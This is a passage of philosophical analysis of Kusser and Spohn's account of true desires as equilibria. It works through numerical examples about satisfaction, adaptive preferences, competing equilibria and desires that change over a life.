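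Enoch replies to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's answer seems good enough for the sweetheart and ice cream examples. It explains why information matters without assuming that some desires are better than others.

Giving a person accurate information and seeing what she then wants works less well when the information itself depends on what she wants. Sobel says that the objects of our desires "have a nature not of our making". That is true of the violin, but how it would feel to play it is partly of Mara's making, because it depends on how much she wants to play. An accurate forecast for a half-hearted Mara would differ from one for a keen Mara, so we can't just show her what playing is like and see how much she wants it.

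Kusser and Spohn's definition suggests how to extend the answer. Imagine a watch whose reading slightly changes the time. If it showed three o'clock and thereby made it ten past three, it would be wrong. It would be right only if it showed the time that its reading produced. There might be several such readings, or none. A desire in equilibrium is like a correct reading on this watch, and that gives us a reason to correct Mara's beliefs even though the value of playing depends on her desire.

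### The view that actual desires are enough

Some philosophers would rather do without idealisation. If full information is hard to make sense of and the arguments for it are weak, the simplest response is to go back to people's actual desires. The usual objection is that people often want things that are bad for them. Heathwood (2005) tries to show that a theory based on actual desires can explain this.

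He imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Drinking is good for him in itself, because it fulfils a strong desire, but bad for him all things considered, because it will make him ill and the illness will frustrate many other desires. To show that the drink is good in itself, he compares his two possible lives up to a few minutes after he drinks or refrains, before any illness starts. Up to that point, he is better off if he drinks, because his throat is no longer parched.

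On the simple theory he defends, a fulfilled intrinsic desire is good for a person in proportion to its strength, and a frustrated one is bad in the same proportion. Suppose that Ruth still wants her bakery for its own sake with strength 2, and wants contentment with strength 10:

- At the bakery, she has the shop but no contentment: 2 − 10 = −8.
- At the insurance office, suppose she would have been content without the shop: 10 − 2 = 8.

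Getting the bakery was good for Ruth in itself but bad for her overall, and we can say so without asking what she would have wanted if she had been informed. Heathwood adds that this explanation, unlike the appeal to information, does not depend on a guess about psychology. Someone with a severe cherry allergy might still crave cherry pie after learning all the facts.

He is also relaxed about desires with dubious origins. If a late-night advertisement makes him want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair, he will probably lose interest by the time it arrives, and then having it does him no good. But he thinks it would be paternalistic to deny that he has benefited if he is delighted with it.

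This account of what is good for Ruth seems right, or at least as good as its rivals. But we can't use it to judge whether her desire for the bakery was mistaken, because it takes her desires as given and evaluates their results. Kusser and Spohn also start from an actual desire, the desire for satisfaction, but they use it to criticise other desires.

Counting only intrinsic desires also raises a difficulty. Heathwood himself mentions a father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card, perhaps only because of what they will lead to. Seeing them still seems good for the father. A controlled desire, like Mara's desire to play the violin, is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic in the ordinary way, so anyone who bases a theory on actual desires has to decide whether fulfilling it counts.

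Donald Hubin's version is closer to the friend's remark to Ruth. According to Sobel, Hubin also relies on actual intrinsic desires, but he takes a person's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. On this view, the friend may have been literally right. But disappointment can have other causes. If Ruth opened her bakery in the month her mother died, her disappointment would be poor evidence about what she had wanted for the previous ten years.

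### Preferences about the idealising conditions

Suppose that Mara's uncle likes to act on instinct, and would rather make his own mistakes than know in advance what he would have preferred. If a philosopher tells him that with full information he would want to move to the coast, he may well ask why that is relevant to him.

Williams's answer to people like the uncle was that every rational person who deliberates has a general interest in being correctly informed, so correcting someone's beliefs serves an interest of their own. Sobel rejects this justification. Another problem is that it makes the authority of information depend on a preference, and preferences differ. The uncle may want to know whether the bridge ahead is safe but not how happy he would be in Cornwall.

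Rosati looks to what someone would want under conditions that the person herself accepts as authoritative when she is sober and aware. Norlin describes the ordinary conditions Rosati has in mind as ones in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. This gives the uncle a say. But somebody still has to decide that sobriety matters, and a drunk uncle might disagree. If we ask what he would accept under better conditions, we have to say what makes those conditions better, and the same problem arises again.

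Yudkowsky's proposal also includes people's wishes about the procedure. It is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If people's current wishes decide how to extrapolate, their ignorance and prejudice can affect the whole result. We can't use the wishes they would have after extrapolation instead, because we can't identify those until we have chosen a method.

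Kusser and Spohn depend less on such preferences, because they don't need to assume that Mara's uncle cares about information in general. If he wants to stay inland because he thinks it will make him content, he is relying on a forecast, even if he dislikes forecasts. If staying inland won't make him content, he is wrong by his own standard.

That defence covers the decision to correct beliefs about satisfaction, but it does not cover every choice the correction requires. Someone has to choose how detailed a description of Mara to use when estimating her chance of enjoyment, and which ways of becoming keen to consider. If Mara made these choices herself, she could count only the histories with an inspiring teacher, put her chance at 0.8 and declare that her desire of strength 7 had been true all along. Her wishes therefore can't determine these choices, and Kusser and Spohn do not say what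 should.

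## Choosing among several equilibria

In the threshold case, playing the violin is worth 1 to a half-hearted Mara and 7 to a keen one, and both numbers satisfy equation (3). Kusser and Spohn pick the larger because it gives the most expected satisfaction of all the strengths that qualify. The calculation supports this, since a half-hearted Mara can expect satisfaction worth 2 and a keen one satisfaction worth 8, before subtracting the effort of practising. As long as the disutility of that effort is the same in both states, the higher equilibrium always brings more expected satisfaction.

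The two Maras can even agree about this. Both want satisfaction with strength 10, so the half-hearted one can see that she would get more of it if she were keen. But this reason differs in kind from the one behind equation (3), which tests whether a desire fits what its object is worth. Strengths of 1 and 7 both pass that test, so Kusser and Spohn choose between them by asking which desire would be better to have, much as an ideal advisor would. They ask this only about desires that pass the test.

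### Counting blades of grass

John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose that counting grass would take Mara as much effort as playing the violin. Suppose also that she would be certain to enjoy it if she wanted to do it with a strength of at least 3, and certain not to enjoy it otherwise. Counting grass then has equilibria at −1 and −1 + 10 × 1 = 9. Since 9 is more than the violin's 7, the maximal rule implies that Mara truly wants to count grass more than she wants to play the violin, even if she has never thought about counting grass.

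Kusser and Spohn could reply that hardly anyone is like this. However keen the real Mara was at breakfast, she would be bored by lunchtime, so there would be no equilibrium in which she stayed keen. This is a good reply, because wanting a thing doesn't guarantee enjoying it, and so the rule is less permissive than it looks. But the reply depends on people's tendency to get bored, which a pill might change.

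If the pill only makes Mara want to count grass, and she then enjoys it because of her existing disposition, the equilibrium at 9 existed before she took the pill. If the pill also changes how she responds to grass, her true desire is −1 before the pill and 9 after it, and the definition gives no reason to rank either version of her above the other.

A half-hearted Mara can't reach a strength of 7 just by adjusting her desire to her beliefs. Something has to make her keen, such as an inspiring teacher. A rule that excludes any equilibrium she could reach only if something altered her may therefore exclude the teacher as well as the pill. To exclude only the pill, someone would have to explain how the two differ, which Kusser and Spohn don't try to do.

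### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine* extends the pill's effect from grass to everything, imagining minor brain surgery that makes a person want whatever actually happens. Afterwards she has no frustrated desires, enjoys everything, and becomes lethargic because she doesn't want to change anything. The example is a counterpart to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a problem for hedonists, which gives people pleasant experiences of things that aren't happening. The desire machine is a problem for anyone who thinks that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want.

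The example also affects Kusser and Spohn, although they aren't offering a theory of well-being. They can usually appeal to the gap between getting what one wants and being satisfied, which is how they would explain Ruth's disappointment with her bakery, but there is no such gap after the surgery.

One way to reject the machine is to judge a change of desires by the desires the person had beforehand. Someone who wants to end an injustice can see that after the surgery she would do nothing about it. But *The Desire Machine* argues that this standard counts against almost every change of desires. People who stop wanting something also stop trying to get it, so the change is nearly always a mistake by the desires they had before. By this standard, children who wanted to be astronauts should never have given up the idea.

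That overstates the loss for anyone who already wants to be satisfied. A child who wants to go into space, but wants even more to be happy, may have good reason by her own desires to switch to wanting something that will make her happier. Unfortunately, the same is true of Mara and the pill. If all she wants is satisfaction, she should give up the violin at 7 for the grass at 9. Her old desires give her a reason to refuse only if they include one that counts against the pill, such as a wish not to spend her life on a lawn.

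Judging the options by the desires she would have afterwards again favours the machine. Suppose she could acquire either a wish to go to Mars or a wish to take up woodworking. Afterwards she would prefer whichever she had come to want, so the obvious tie-breaker is that woodworking is easier to arrange. But if desires are better the easier they are to fulfil, the best desires are those that are already fulfilled, and those are the only desires the machine gives her.

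Another answer is to require a person's desires to be coherent. She shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, for example, or want something while wishing that she didn't. Her desires should change only in small steps that make them more coherent as a whole. This rules out the surgery, but it also rules out growing up, since what a woman wants at forty is hardly a more coherent version of what she wanted at five. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia was consistent with his other desires. Even if coherence gives a person a reason to stay out of the machine, it doesn't imply that she would be worse off inside.

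*The Desire Machine* also objects that observation keeps our beliefs in touch with the world, but it is unclear what would do this for desires. For Kusser and Spohn, experience of satisfaction could do it, since a person can find out whether getting what she wanted satisfied her, as Ruth did. This is an advantage over coherence alone, but it doesn't help with the machine, because everyone who comes out of it finds that she is satisfied.

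*The Desire Machine* argues that some things are more worth wanting than others. A desire fits what is desirable, just as fear fits what is dangerous. The better a desire fits, the more good it does a person to fulfil it. If the violin had a weight of 0.9 and counting grass a weight of 0.1, Mara's 7 would become 6.3 and her 9 would become 0.9. The weights needn't be the same for everyone, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner.

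The weights still have to come from something other than what the person happens to want, so Kusser and Spohn would have to give up their aim of criticising people's desires by those people's own standards. They would probably do better to accept the odd result about the pill. They define a true desire as one that satisfies, and which satisfactions are worth having is a separate question.

### Sour grapes

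People often adjust their desires without any surgery. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the story against utilitarians who want to distribute goods according to people's preferences. By that standard, nobody loses anything if the fox goes without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

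The maximal rule deals with the fox rather well. Suppose the grapes have a 0.9 chance of satisfying him if he wants them with a strength of 3 or more, and a 0.1 chance if he wants them less. Satisfaction is again worth 10, and this time there is no effort to subtract, so the equilibria are 1 and 9. If the fox has lost interest because he believes the grapes are sour, correcting his belief fixes the mistake. If he has simply stopped caring about grapes, he has made no mistake, and his indifference is in equilibrium at 1. His true desire is still 9, because equation (3) depends on what the grapes would do for him if he had them. Somebody who distributed grapes according to true desires would therefore count leaving him out as a loss.

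The rule helps less when people come to love what they have. Suppose a woman could find work only as a seamstress and has grown so fond of sewing that nothing else would now satisfy her as much. By the definition, sewing is what she truly wants most. Elster objects to preferences that people form because they lack alternatives, but equation (3) has no term for how a desire arose.

### Comparing possible selves

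The problem of choosing between two Maras also comes up for whole lives. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who can become either a philosopher in Oxford or a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. In another example, a person knows that marriage would make her so demanding about marriage that she would rather be single, but that if she stays single she will wish she were married. One of Bykvist's sets of numbers fits her case. Positive numbers mean that she is in favour of a life and negative numbers that she is against it:

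| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Neither version of her is a neutral judge. Bykvist proposes asking each version to rate only the life she would be leading, then comparing the ratings. The married woman gives marriage −2 and the single woman gives being single 6, so she is better off single. The single woman would give marriage an 8, but that doesn't matter because she would not be the one living it.

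More information wouldn't always remove the conflict. If the single woman learned that she would dislike being married, she might well stop wanting it. But Bykvist points out that some desires don't depend on whether they will last. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she will go on wanting it, just as a person can want to be honest in future even if by then she no longer cares about honesty.

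The proposal can go against a preference that both versions of the person share. Suppose that if she led life A, she would rate A at 0 and B at −2, and if she led life B, she would rate A at 8 and B at 6. She would prefer A either way, yet Bykvist concludes that B is better for her, because she would be glad of B if she led it but indifferent to A if she led that. Ruth's case makes this conclusion seem less perverse, since she would have gone on preferring the bakery for as long as she stayed at the insurance office.

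For Mara, the method gives the same answer as the maximal rule, because the half-hearted Mara rates her own playing at 1 and the keen Mara rates hers at 7. Bykvist therefore gives Kusser and Spohn some independent support, but he also shares their difficulty with pills and machines, since a contented grass-counter would rate her own life very highly. He can more easily avoid this difficulty, because he assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic, and he allows for theories on which preferences decide only between lives that are equally worth leading.

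### Several desires at once

Now suppose Mara has two desires to settle instead of one. How much she enjoys playing and painting depends on how much she wants to do each, and her two equations have two joint solutions. In one, she wants to play with strength 7 and to paint with strength 1. In the other, the strengths are 2 and 5. Neither solution has the larger strength for both desires, so "choose the largest" no longer picks one out.

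Both equilibria are maximal in the usual mathematical sense, because no other equilibrium is higher in both desires. Kusser and Spohn write of "a maximal equilibrium", so perhaps they would accept that Mara has two sets of true desires. But then the definition wouldn't settle whether she truly wants to play more than she wants to paint.

The problem arises only if wanting one activity more can make either activity less enjoyable. Otherwise, a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski would guarantee an equilibrium in which both desires are at least as strong as in any other. Mara would then have an equilibrium of at least (7, 5). She might have no such equilibrium because, if she longs to be at her easel, she will resent every hour with the violin.

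When desires do compete, we need a further rule, and the plausible ones disagree:

| What we compare | (7, 1) | (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two strengths | 8 | 7 |
| The stronger desire | 7 | 5 |
| The weaker desire | 1 | 2 |
| The average, if she plays for a third of her free time and paints for the rest | 3 | 4 |

The maximal rule was chosen because it was expected to give the most satisfaction, so the obvious extension is to choose the equilibrium with the most satisfaction overall. If playing and painting each bring their own enjoyment, and she will do both equally, we can add the satisfaction from each. If she values them only because either could make her content with her life, adding them may count the same contentment twice. So the right rule depends on what kind of satisfaction she wants and how she will spend her time.

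Adding utilities also requires a common scale. Decision theory leaves the zero and unit of a person's utilities arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This isn't a problem for one Mara with one set of desires, because gambles can put everything she wants on the same scale. If contentment is worth 10 to her and its absence 0, and she is indifferent between playing for certain and a 0.7 chance of contentment, then playing is worth 7.

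But the Mara who mainly wants to play and the Mara who mainly wants to paint have different desires, so we have to measure them separately. To compare the results, we need two fixed points that mean the same on both scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for thermometers. Here they are contentment at 10 and its absence at 0. Suppose the painter cares twice as much about contentment as the violinist does. On the violinist's scale, the painter's (2, 5) would become (4, 10), with a sum of 14 instead of 7. We couldn't learn this from either Mara's choices, because gambles measure how much she wants other things only relative to contentment.

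The comparison of 1 with 7 already depends on the same assumption. If the half-hearted Mara cared eight times as much about satisfaction as the keen one, her 1 would become 8 and she would come out ahead. Bykvist also needs to compare the strength of attitudes between possible selves, and he replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring each attitude from something the person is indifferent to, which gives the scales a common zero but not a common unit. It seems fair to assume that satisfaction matters equally to two versions of Mara who differ mainly in how they feel about two hobbies, but this is a bolder assumption when the two versions differ in almost everything.

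### Learning to enjoy what one already wants

The maximal rule also requires the value of satisfaction to stay fixed. But Kusser and Spohn allow people to restore equilibrium by changing their satisfactions instead of their desires. Mara did this when she valued the contentment of playing at 12 instead of 10, which justified wanting the violin with strength 5.

That change left her chance of being content at 0.5. Mara could instead raise it to 0.6 by learning to listen for small improvements in her playing. This would also restore equilibrium, since −1 + 10 × 0.6 = 5. But only learning to listen gets her more of what she wanted all along, because valuing contentment more just changes the standard by which she judges outcomes.

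If Mara could freely change how much she values contentment, there would be no maximal equilibrium. In the threshold case, valuing contentment at 20 would put the keen equilibrium at −1 + 0.8 × 20 = 15, and valuing it at 30 would put it at 23, though her chance of contentment would still be 0.8. To compare equilibria, we have to hold the value of contentment fixed, and the natural choice is the value she gives it now. We would then be judging by only one of her old desires, which avoids most of the conservatism that makes judging by all of them unattractive, since she can still give up the violin, take up painting or learn to love Stravinsky.

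Kusser and Spohn would probably not accept this. They say that equation (3) is a standard for controlling desires as well as for the desires they control, which suggests that even the desire for satisfaction can be revised. If everything may be revised to suit everything else, coherence is the only constraint left. They also remark that adapting one's pleasures isn't irrational. That is easy to accept when it means learning to listen, but harder when it means weakening other pleasures, since Mara could do that by persuading herself that painting is dull, much as the fox persuaded himself that the grapes were sour.

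### Personal equilibrium in economics

Economists have a formally similar idea. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) assume that people feel gains and losses relative to what they expected, and that losses weigh more heavily. What a person expects to do therefore affects what she wants to do. If she can predict her own behaviour, she will expect to do only what she would choose. A plan is a personal equilibrium if she would want to carry it out once she expected to.

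Their main example is a woman who may buy a pair of shoes. Suppose that the shoes are worth 100 dollars to her and cost 120, and that she counts each dollar's worth of gain once and each dollar's worth of loss twice, on top of the ordinary value of what she gets and pays:

| | If she buys | If she doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | −20 | −80 |
| She expected not to buy | −160 | 0 |

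The −80, for example, is the 120 dollars she unexpectedly keeps minus 200 for not getting the shoes she had counted on. She will prefer whichever plan she expects to follow, so both buying and not buying are equilibria, just as wanting the violin with strength 1 and with strength 7 both are.

Kőszegi and Rabin also choose the best equilibrium, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. They can rank the plans because the woman has the same utility function whatever she expects. They assume she will choose the best plan because she is free to make any plan that she will follow through. Here she should plan not to buy, since 0 is better than −20. When there is no uncertainty, the preferred equilibrium is always the choice she would have made if gains and losses didn't matter to her, so she buys only if the shoes are worth the price. Mara has no such ordinary value to decide by, because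 most of what the violin is worth to her depends on how much she wants it. She also can't become keen on it just by planning to be.

In both theories, the best arrangement may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the shoes will be either free or 50 dollars, with equal probability, and the woman now counts losses eight times as heavily as gains. She will take the shoes if they are free. Because she knows this, she gets attached to the idea of having them, so she also buys them if they are 50 dollars. Her average utility is −12.5, which is worse than if the shop had been shut. A plan never to buy would give her 0, but she wouldn't keep to it if the shoes were free. The anxious player is in a similar position, because she can't rationally keep the strength of desire that would suit her best.

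The rules for selecting an equilibrium differ, however. Kőszegi and Rabin compare what the woman ends up with under each plan, which is −20 if she plans to buy and 0 if she doesn't. Kusser and Spohn compare what getting the thing is worth in each state. For the shoes, their method would compare the value of buying if she expected to buy, −20, with its value if she didn't, −160. It would therefore select the plan to buy, although that plan leaves her worse off than the plan not to buy.

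The violin example has the same gap. The keen Mara's 7 is what playing is worth to her if she gets to play. If she breaks her wrist, she may be far unhappier than a half-hearted Mara with the same injury, and equation (3) leaves that out. Kusser and Spohn could instead rank equilibria by what the person will actually end up with, including frustration. But a fox who can't reach the grapes is better off not wanting them, so this new rule would make indifference his true desire. Kusser and Spohn's own rule seems better for defining what someone truly wants, since how much the fox truly wants the grapes shouldn't depend on whether he can reach them.

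## Applying the definition again when the causes of satisfaction change

How much Mara truly wants to play the violin depends on her real chance of enjoying it, and that chance can change. A desire of strength 7 may be true when she starts and too strong a few years later, even if she was right about everything at the start. Similarly, someone who correctly believes at noon that it is raining may be wrong if she still believes it at three. Kusser and Spohn say that because the causes of our satisfactions keep changing, we have to search for our true desires "again and again".

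### How a true desire changes

In the threshold case, a keen player, who wants the violin with a strength of 3 or more, has a 0.8 chance of enjoying it. Suppose the chance is this high because Mara is a beginner and can learn a new piece every month. Later, her progress slows, her favourite teacher moves away, and a keen player's chance falls each year, while a half-hearted player's chance stays at 0.2.

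| Year | A keen player's chance | Mara's true desire | How much too strong a desire of 7 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |

The keen equilibrium disappears when Mara's chance drops below 0.4, and her true desire falls abruptly. Above 0.4, each drop of 0.02 in her chance lowers her true desire by 0.2, but a drop from 0.41 to 0.39 lowers it from 3.1 to 1. She might lose interest in the violin over a single winter and look for a dramatic cause, when her enjoyment had been declining steadily for years.

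If a new teacher then restored a keen player's chance to 0.8, Mara's true desire would return to 7 at once, but her actual desire might stay at 1, which is also still in equilibrium.

An improvement in a half-hearted player's chance would do more for her. Suppose she joins a beginners' orchestra where even people who don't much care about music have a good time, and this chance rises from 0.2 to 0.45. Playing is then worth 3.5 to her, which is above the threshold, so the half-hearted equilibrium no longer exists. As her desire to play rises to match what playing is worth to her, she becomes keen, and her desire settles at 7.

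These possibilities suggest a kinder version of what the friend said to Ruth. Perhaps a bakery would very probably have made her content during most of the ten years she wanted one, but she had changed by the time she could afford it. If so, she did truly want it once, and the friend should have said that she no longer did.

How quickly a true desire changes also depends on what the person wants. If Mara decides each autumn whether to play for another year, her true desires are 7, 5, 3 and 1, as in the table. But suppose she has to sign up for a four-year course. Her average chance of enjoyment, if she stays keen, is 0.5, so the course is worth −1 + 10 × 0.5 = 4 a year. Her true desire for the course can have that strength even though she will have little desire for the last year when it comes. The probabilities already include the decline, so the decline by itself gives her no reason to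 revise her desire for the course. She has to revise it only if the probabilities themselves change, as the chance of rain on Saturday changes during the week.

### Recalculating and losing an equilibrium

When a person learns that something doesn't satisfy her, sometimes she only has to recalculate its expected utility. Kusser and Spohn give the example of a diner who orders an exotic dish and doesn't much like it. Suppose that enjoying a meal has a utility of 4 for her and that she gave herself a 0.5 chance of enjoying the dish. Its expected utility was then 2, so she chose it over the noodles, which had an expected utility of 1.5. After tasting the dish, she lowers the chance to 0.1 and its expected utility falls to 0.4, so next time she will order the noodles.

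Kusser and Spohn contrast this with "running on empty", as when the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades or a love wears out. In these cases, the desire affected the satisfaction. When the person changes her beliefs about what will satisfy her, her desires no longer fit together and she has to look for a new equilibrium, but Kusser and Spohn think she has no hint of where to find it.

This seems exaggerated if only one desire is involved and the person knows the probabilities. When a keen player's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.6, Mara needs hardly more arithmetic than the diner did to work out that the violin is now worth 5 to her and that 5 is an equilibrium.

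It is more convincing in ordinary life. The rock fan may know exactly how little a concert is now worth to him. If someone suggests gardening, he can ask whether a desire to garden would be in equilibrium, but he can't get the idea of gardening from equation (3). He also has little idea how much he would enjoy gardening if he really wanted to do it.

When a passion fades, other desires can fall out of equilibrium too. A woman who has stopped loving her husband may no longer enjoy the house, the Sunday walks or his friends, because she mainly liked sharing them with him. She then has several desires to revise at once, and she can't settle how much she wants the house until she knows how much she wants the rest.

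The rock fan's case is harder than the diner's because of the circle, whether the world changed or they were wrong from the start. A diner may get tired of a dish she has loved for years, and she still only has to lower one number. Mara may discover that a keen player's chance was 0.35 all along, and she then loses the keen equilibrium even though only her beliefs have changed.

An outside observer may find it hard to tell what has changed. Suppose a couple are less content five years after their wedding. Marriage may have become less likely to satisfy people who want it as much as the couple did when they married, or the couple may now want it less and so enjoy it less. A survey could not separate these explanations without asking both how content they were and how much they still wanted to be married.

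### Learning what to want

Kusser and Spohn call equation (3) a model of learning, though only in a weak sense. They mean that a rational person whose desires are out of equilibrium should change them, and that the change should lead to some new equilibrium.

This is much less guidance than probability theory gives for beliefs. If you draw a card from a full pack and learn that it is red, the only rational change is to raise your probability that it is a heart from a quarter to a half. Equation (3) gives Mara acceptable strengths, sometimes several, and doesn't specify how quickly she should reach one. But it gives her more guidance than the ordinary theory, under which she could rationally keep a basic desire forever, however little she got from fulfilling it.

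Mara will learn mainly from her own experience, which can mislead her. Suppose that a keen player has a 0.6 chance of enjoying each evening's practice, independently of the others. About 5% of keen players will have three or fewer good evenings out of the first ten. If Mara is one of them, she may conclude that her chance is about 0.3, stop being keen, and never find out that she was unlucky. Each time she searches again, she therefore has to reconsider the desires she has given up as well as the ones she still has.

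Kusser and Spohn think a rational person must seek true desires but doesn't have to have them, and a change in the causes of satisfaction shows why. When Mara's teacher decides to leave, Mara's real chance of enjoying next year's lessons falls before anyone has told her. If rationality required true desires, the teacher's decision would make Mara irrational without her knowing. But she would be irrational only if she noticed that she had stopped enjoying the lessons, had no other reason to want them, and still wanted them just as much.

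They suggest that Kant and Rawls may have had in mind this search for desires that will satisfy a person when they connected happiness with a rational person's will and plans. That would make the connection more plausible, since people who look for such desires often find some.

But checking whether one is satisfied can change how satisfied one is. Zerwas, Ford and colleagues found that people who kept judging how happy they were tended to have lower well-being. If Mara asked herself after every scale whether she was enjoying it, she might lower her chance of enjoying the violin from 0.45 to 0.35. That drop would end a keen equilibrium, so it would be wiser for her to ask once a term.

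### Changes that a person foresees

In the first year, while she is still keen on the violin, Mara may expect to care much less about it by the fourth, and wonder whether to do anything about that. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), argues that the usual models leave out information she would need.

These models represent a person's future as a tree, which shows the beliefs and desires she would have at each point where she may have to make a decision. Under the most widely accepted rule, sophisticated choice, she predicts what her later selves will choose and then does the best she can given those predictions. Under a rival rule, resolute choice, she makes the later decisions now and sticks to them. Spohn thinks that each rule is reasonable in some situations, but that the tree doesn't show which situation she is in.

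He illustrates this with two stories. In the first, he is reading a beautiful travel brochure late in the evening and longs for a holiday that costs 3,000 euros. He can decide now to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the second, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers whose goods he doesn't think are worth even 5 euros. He can resolve to ignore them, or listen and perhaps let them change his mind.

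The holiday story and the hawker story have the same decision tree. In each, a person now gives one option a utility of 1 and the other 0, and can either protect this preference or leave it open, with a 0.5 chance that it will reverse. Yet a sensible person might well sleep on the holiday decision and ignore the hawkers. Spohn concludes that the models leave out whether the person regards the possible later point of view as better or worse than the present one. He doesn't think either story has an objectively correct choice. He admits that adding detail to the tree could distinguish the stories, but he expects that similar examples would then cause the same trouble.

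Spohn's other pair of stories, about changing beliefs, is less convincing. A patient can take a test that may show whether he needs a treatment. A traveller knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11, and may forget one of these times overnight unless he writes them down. Spohn says that the same decision tree fits both stories, although the patient should take the test and the traveller should prevent the change by making a note. But with Spohn's probabilities, the traveller never forgets the correct time. If he is equally likely to forget either time, Spohn's utilities make the test worth 1 and the risk of forgetting worth −1, compared with 0 for leaving things as they are, so an ordinary calculation can distinguish the two cases.

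The holiday and hawker examples are still enough to make the point. Mara's case is easier than either in one way, because she gives satisfaction a utility of 10 every year and so can compare the years by a fixed standard. If she is keen, she can expect satisfaction worth 8 in the first year and 2 in the fourth. That gives her a reason to prevent the decline if she can do so without much trouble, perhaps by finding another good teacher. If she can't prevent it, she has no reason to keep a desire of strength 7.

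Spohn acknowledges that few philosophers assess intrinsic desires as rational or irrational. Most treat them as given, and most who criticise them do so on moral grounds. He describes his work with Kusser as a "minority position" and places himself, with a bad conscience, in "the patronizing camp". He is perhaps too hard on himself, because using equation (3) to judge Mara's desire to play by her own desire for satisfaction is only mildly patronising.

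### Better and worse points of view

Spohn had already proposed a way to supply the missing information. His main example in *Strategic Rationality* (1999) is a dinner party in the country, where he expects to get pleasantly drunk. Taking a taxi both ways has a utility of −40. If he drives there, taking a taxi home has a utility of −30, but he knows that once he is drunk he will assign driving home a utility of only −5 and will do it. His sober utility for driving home is −50. He should trust his sober judgement and order the taxi now, because −40 is better than −50.

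The rule behind this is to assess later choices from the better point of view. Learning usually improves a person's point of view, while forgetting or drinking usually makes it worse. Changes in intrinsic desires are harder to classify. Spohn thinks people tend to welcome changes that make them more cultivated and resent changes that others force on them, which is why advertisers try to influence us without our noticing. He thinks the sober view of changes that come with age is that they are neither for the better nor for the worse.

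If a change is neither better nor worse and the person can influence whether it happens, Spohn recommends comparing the expected utility in each situation, measured by that situation's own standards, and choosing the situation where it is higher. This is close to Bykvist's method for comparing possible selves and is open to the same doubts about whether the utilities can be measured on a common scale.

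Spohn has continued to develop this idea. His undated *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a proposal for a large research grant, includes the 1992 circle among the problems he wants to work out further. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he presents a decision rule based on how favourable a person judges the possible changes in her beliefs and desires to be.

That assessment is subjective, so two people who expect the same change can rationally respond in opposite ways. The 1992 definition suggests a less subjective test, which is whether a change brings a person's desires closer to her true ones. By this test, a hawker who talks someone into buying a lamp she will never enjoy has made her desires worse. But if Mara's desire keeps pace with her chance of enjoyment, her desire is true every year, so the test doesn't help with her decline.

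### Judging a whole life by changing desires

If true desires keep changing, it is unclear which of them should count when we ask how well a person's life has gone. Richard Brandt came to think that this problem was fatal to every theory that measures a good life by the satisfaction of desires. Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* discusses the problem using a man who has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his taste changes to easy listening for good. If past desires count, we should apparently play him music he no longer likes. But we can't rely on present desires alone either. Someone who wants to play pushpin, a children's game, today but will want poetry for the rest of his life would be worse off with pushpin forever.

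Some philosophers hope to solve this by counting only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. Heathwood replies that a fully informed person could change her tastes too. True desires are no more stable, since Mara's fell from 7 to 1 even though she always had the right probabilities.

Heathwood answers that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person gets the thing while they want it. So the man should have easy listening at his party, and the other person should have poetry.

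To see what difference this makes for Mara, stretch her four years into four decades. Suppose also that she could paint instead, which takes the same effort and always gives her a 0.5 chance of enjoyment, so that painting is worth −1 + 10 × 0.5 = 4 in every decade. Adding up the decades gives these totals:

| Life | By her true desires in the first decade | By her true desires in the last decade | By her true desires in each decade |
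|---|---|---|---|
| Violin throughout | 28 | 4 | 16 |
| Painting throughout | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Violin for two decades, then painting | 22 | 10 | 20 |

She should play the violin all her life if we judge by her first desires, but she should never have started if we judge by her last. Heathwood's method favours switching halfway, which is surely the best advice.

The method works less well for desires about other times. The ailing parent who saves for the children wants something that will happen after the parent's death, so the parent never wants it and has it at the same time. Heathwood concedes that it isn't clear how his proposal applies to desires about the past or future. He prefers a version in which a person benefits whenever she wants something and believes at the time that it is or will be true. The man then benefits for decades from looking forward to rock and roll, and in the last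 week from looking forward to easy listening. The parent also benefits from believing that the children will be all right.

Kusser and Spohn cannot adopt that version as an account of satisfaction, because someone can believe she has what she wants and feel nothing, as Ruth did in her bakery. But they can use Heathwood's idea about timing, since people feel satisfaction at particular times and it seems natural to count it at those times.

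Mara's totals also depend on contentment being worth 10 to her in every decade. Suppose that in the last two she cares more about her grandchildren and values her own contentment at only 5. Painting would then be worth −1 + 5 × 0.5 = 1.5 a decade instead of 4, although she would enjoy it just as often. Her total for changing halfway would fall from 20 to 15. Changing would still be better than playing the violin throughout (12) or painting throughout (11). But it would be strange to conclude that her old age had gone worse because she had become less concerned with herself.

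## Using the definition to decide what to pursue

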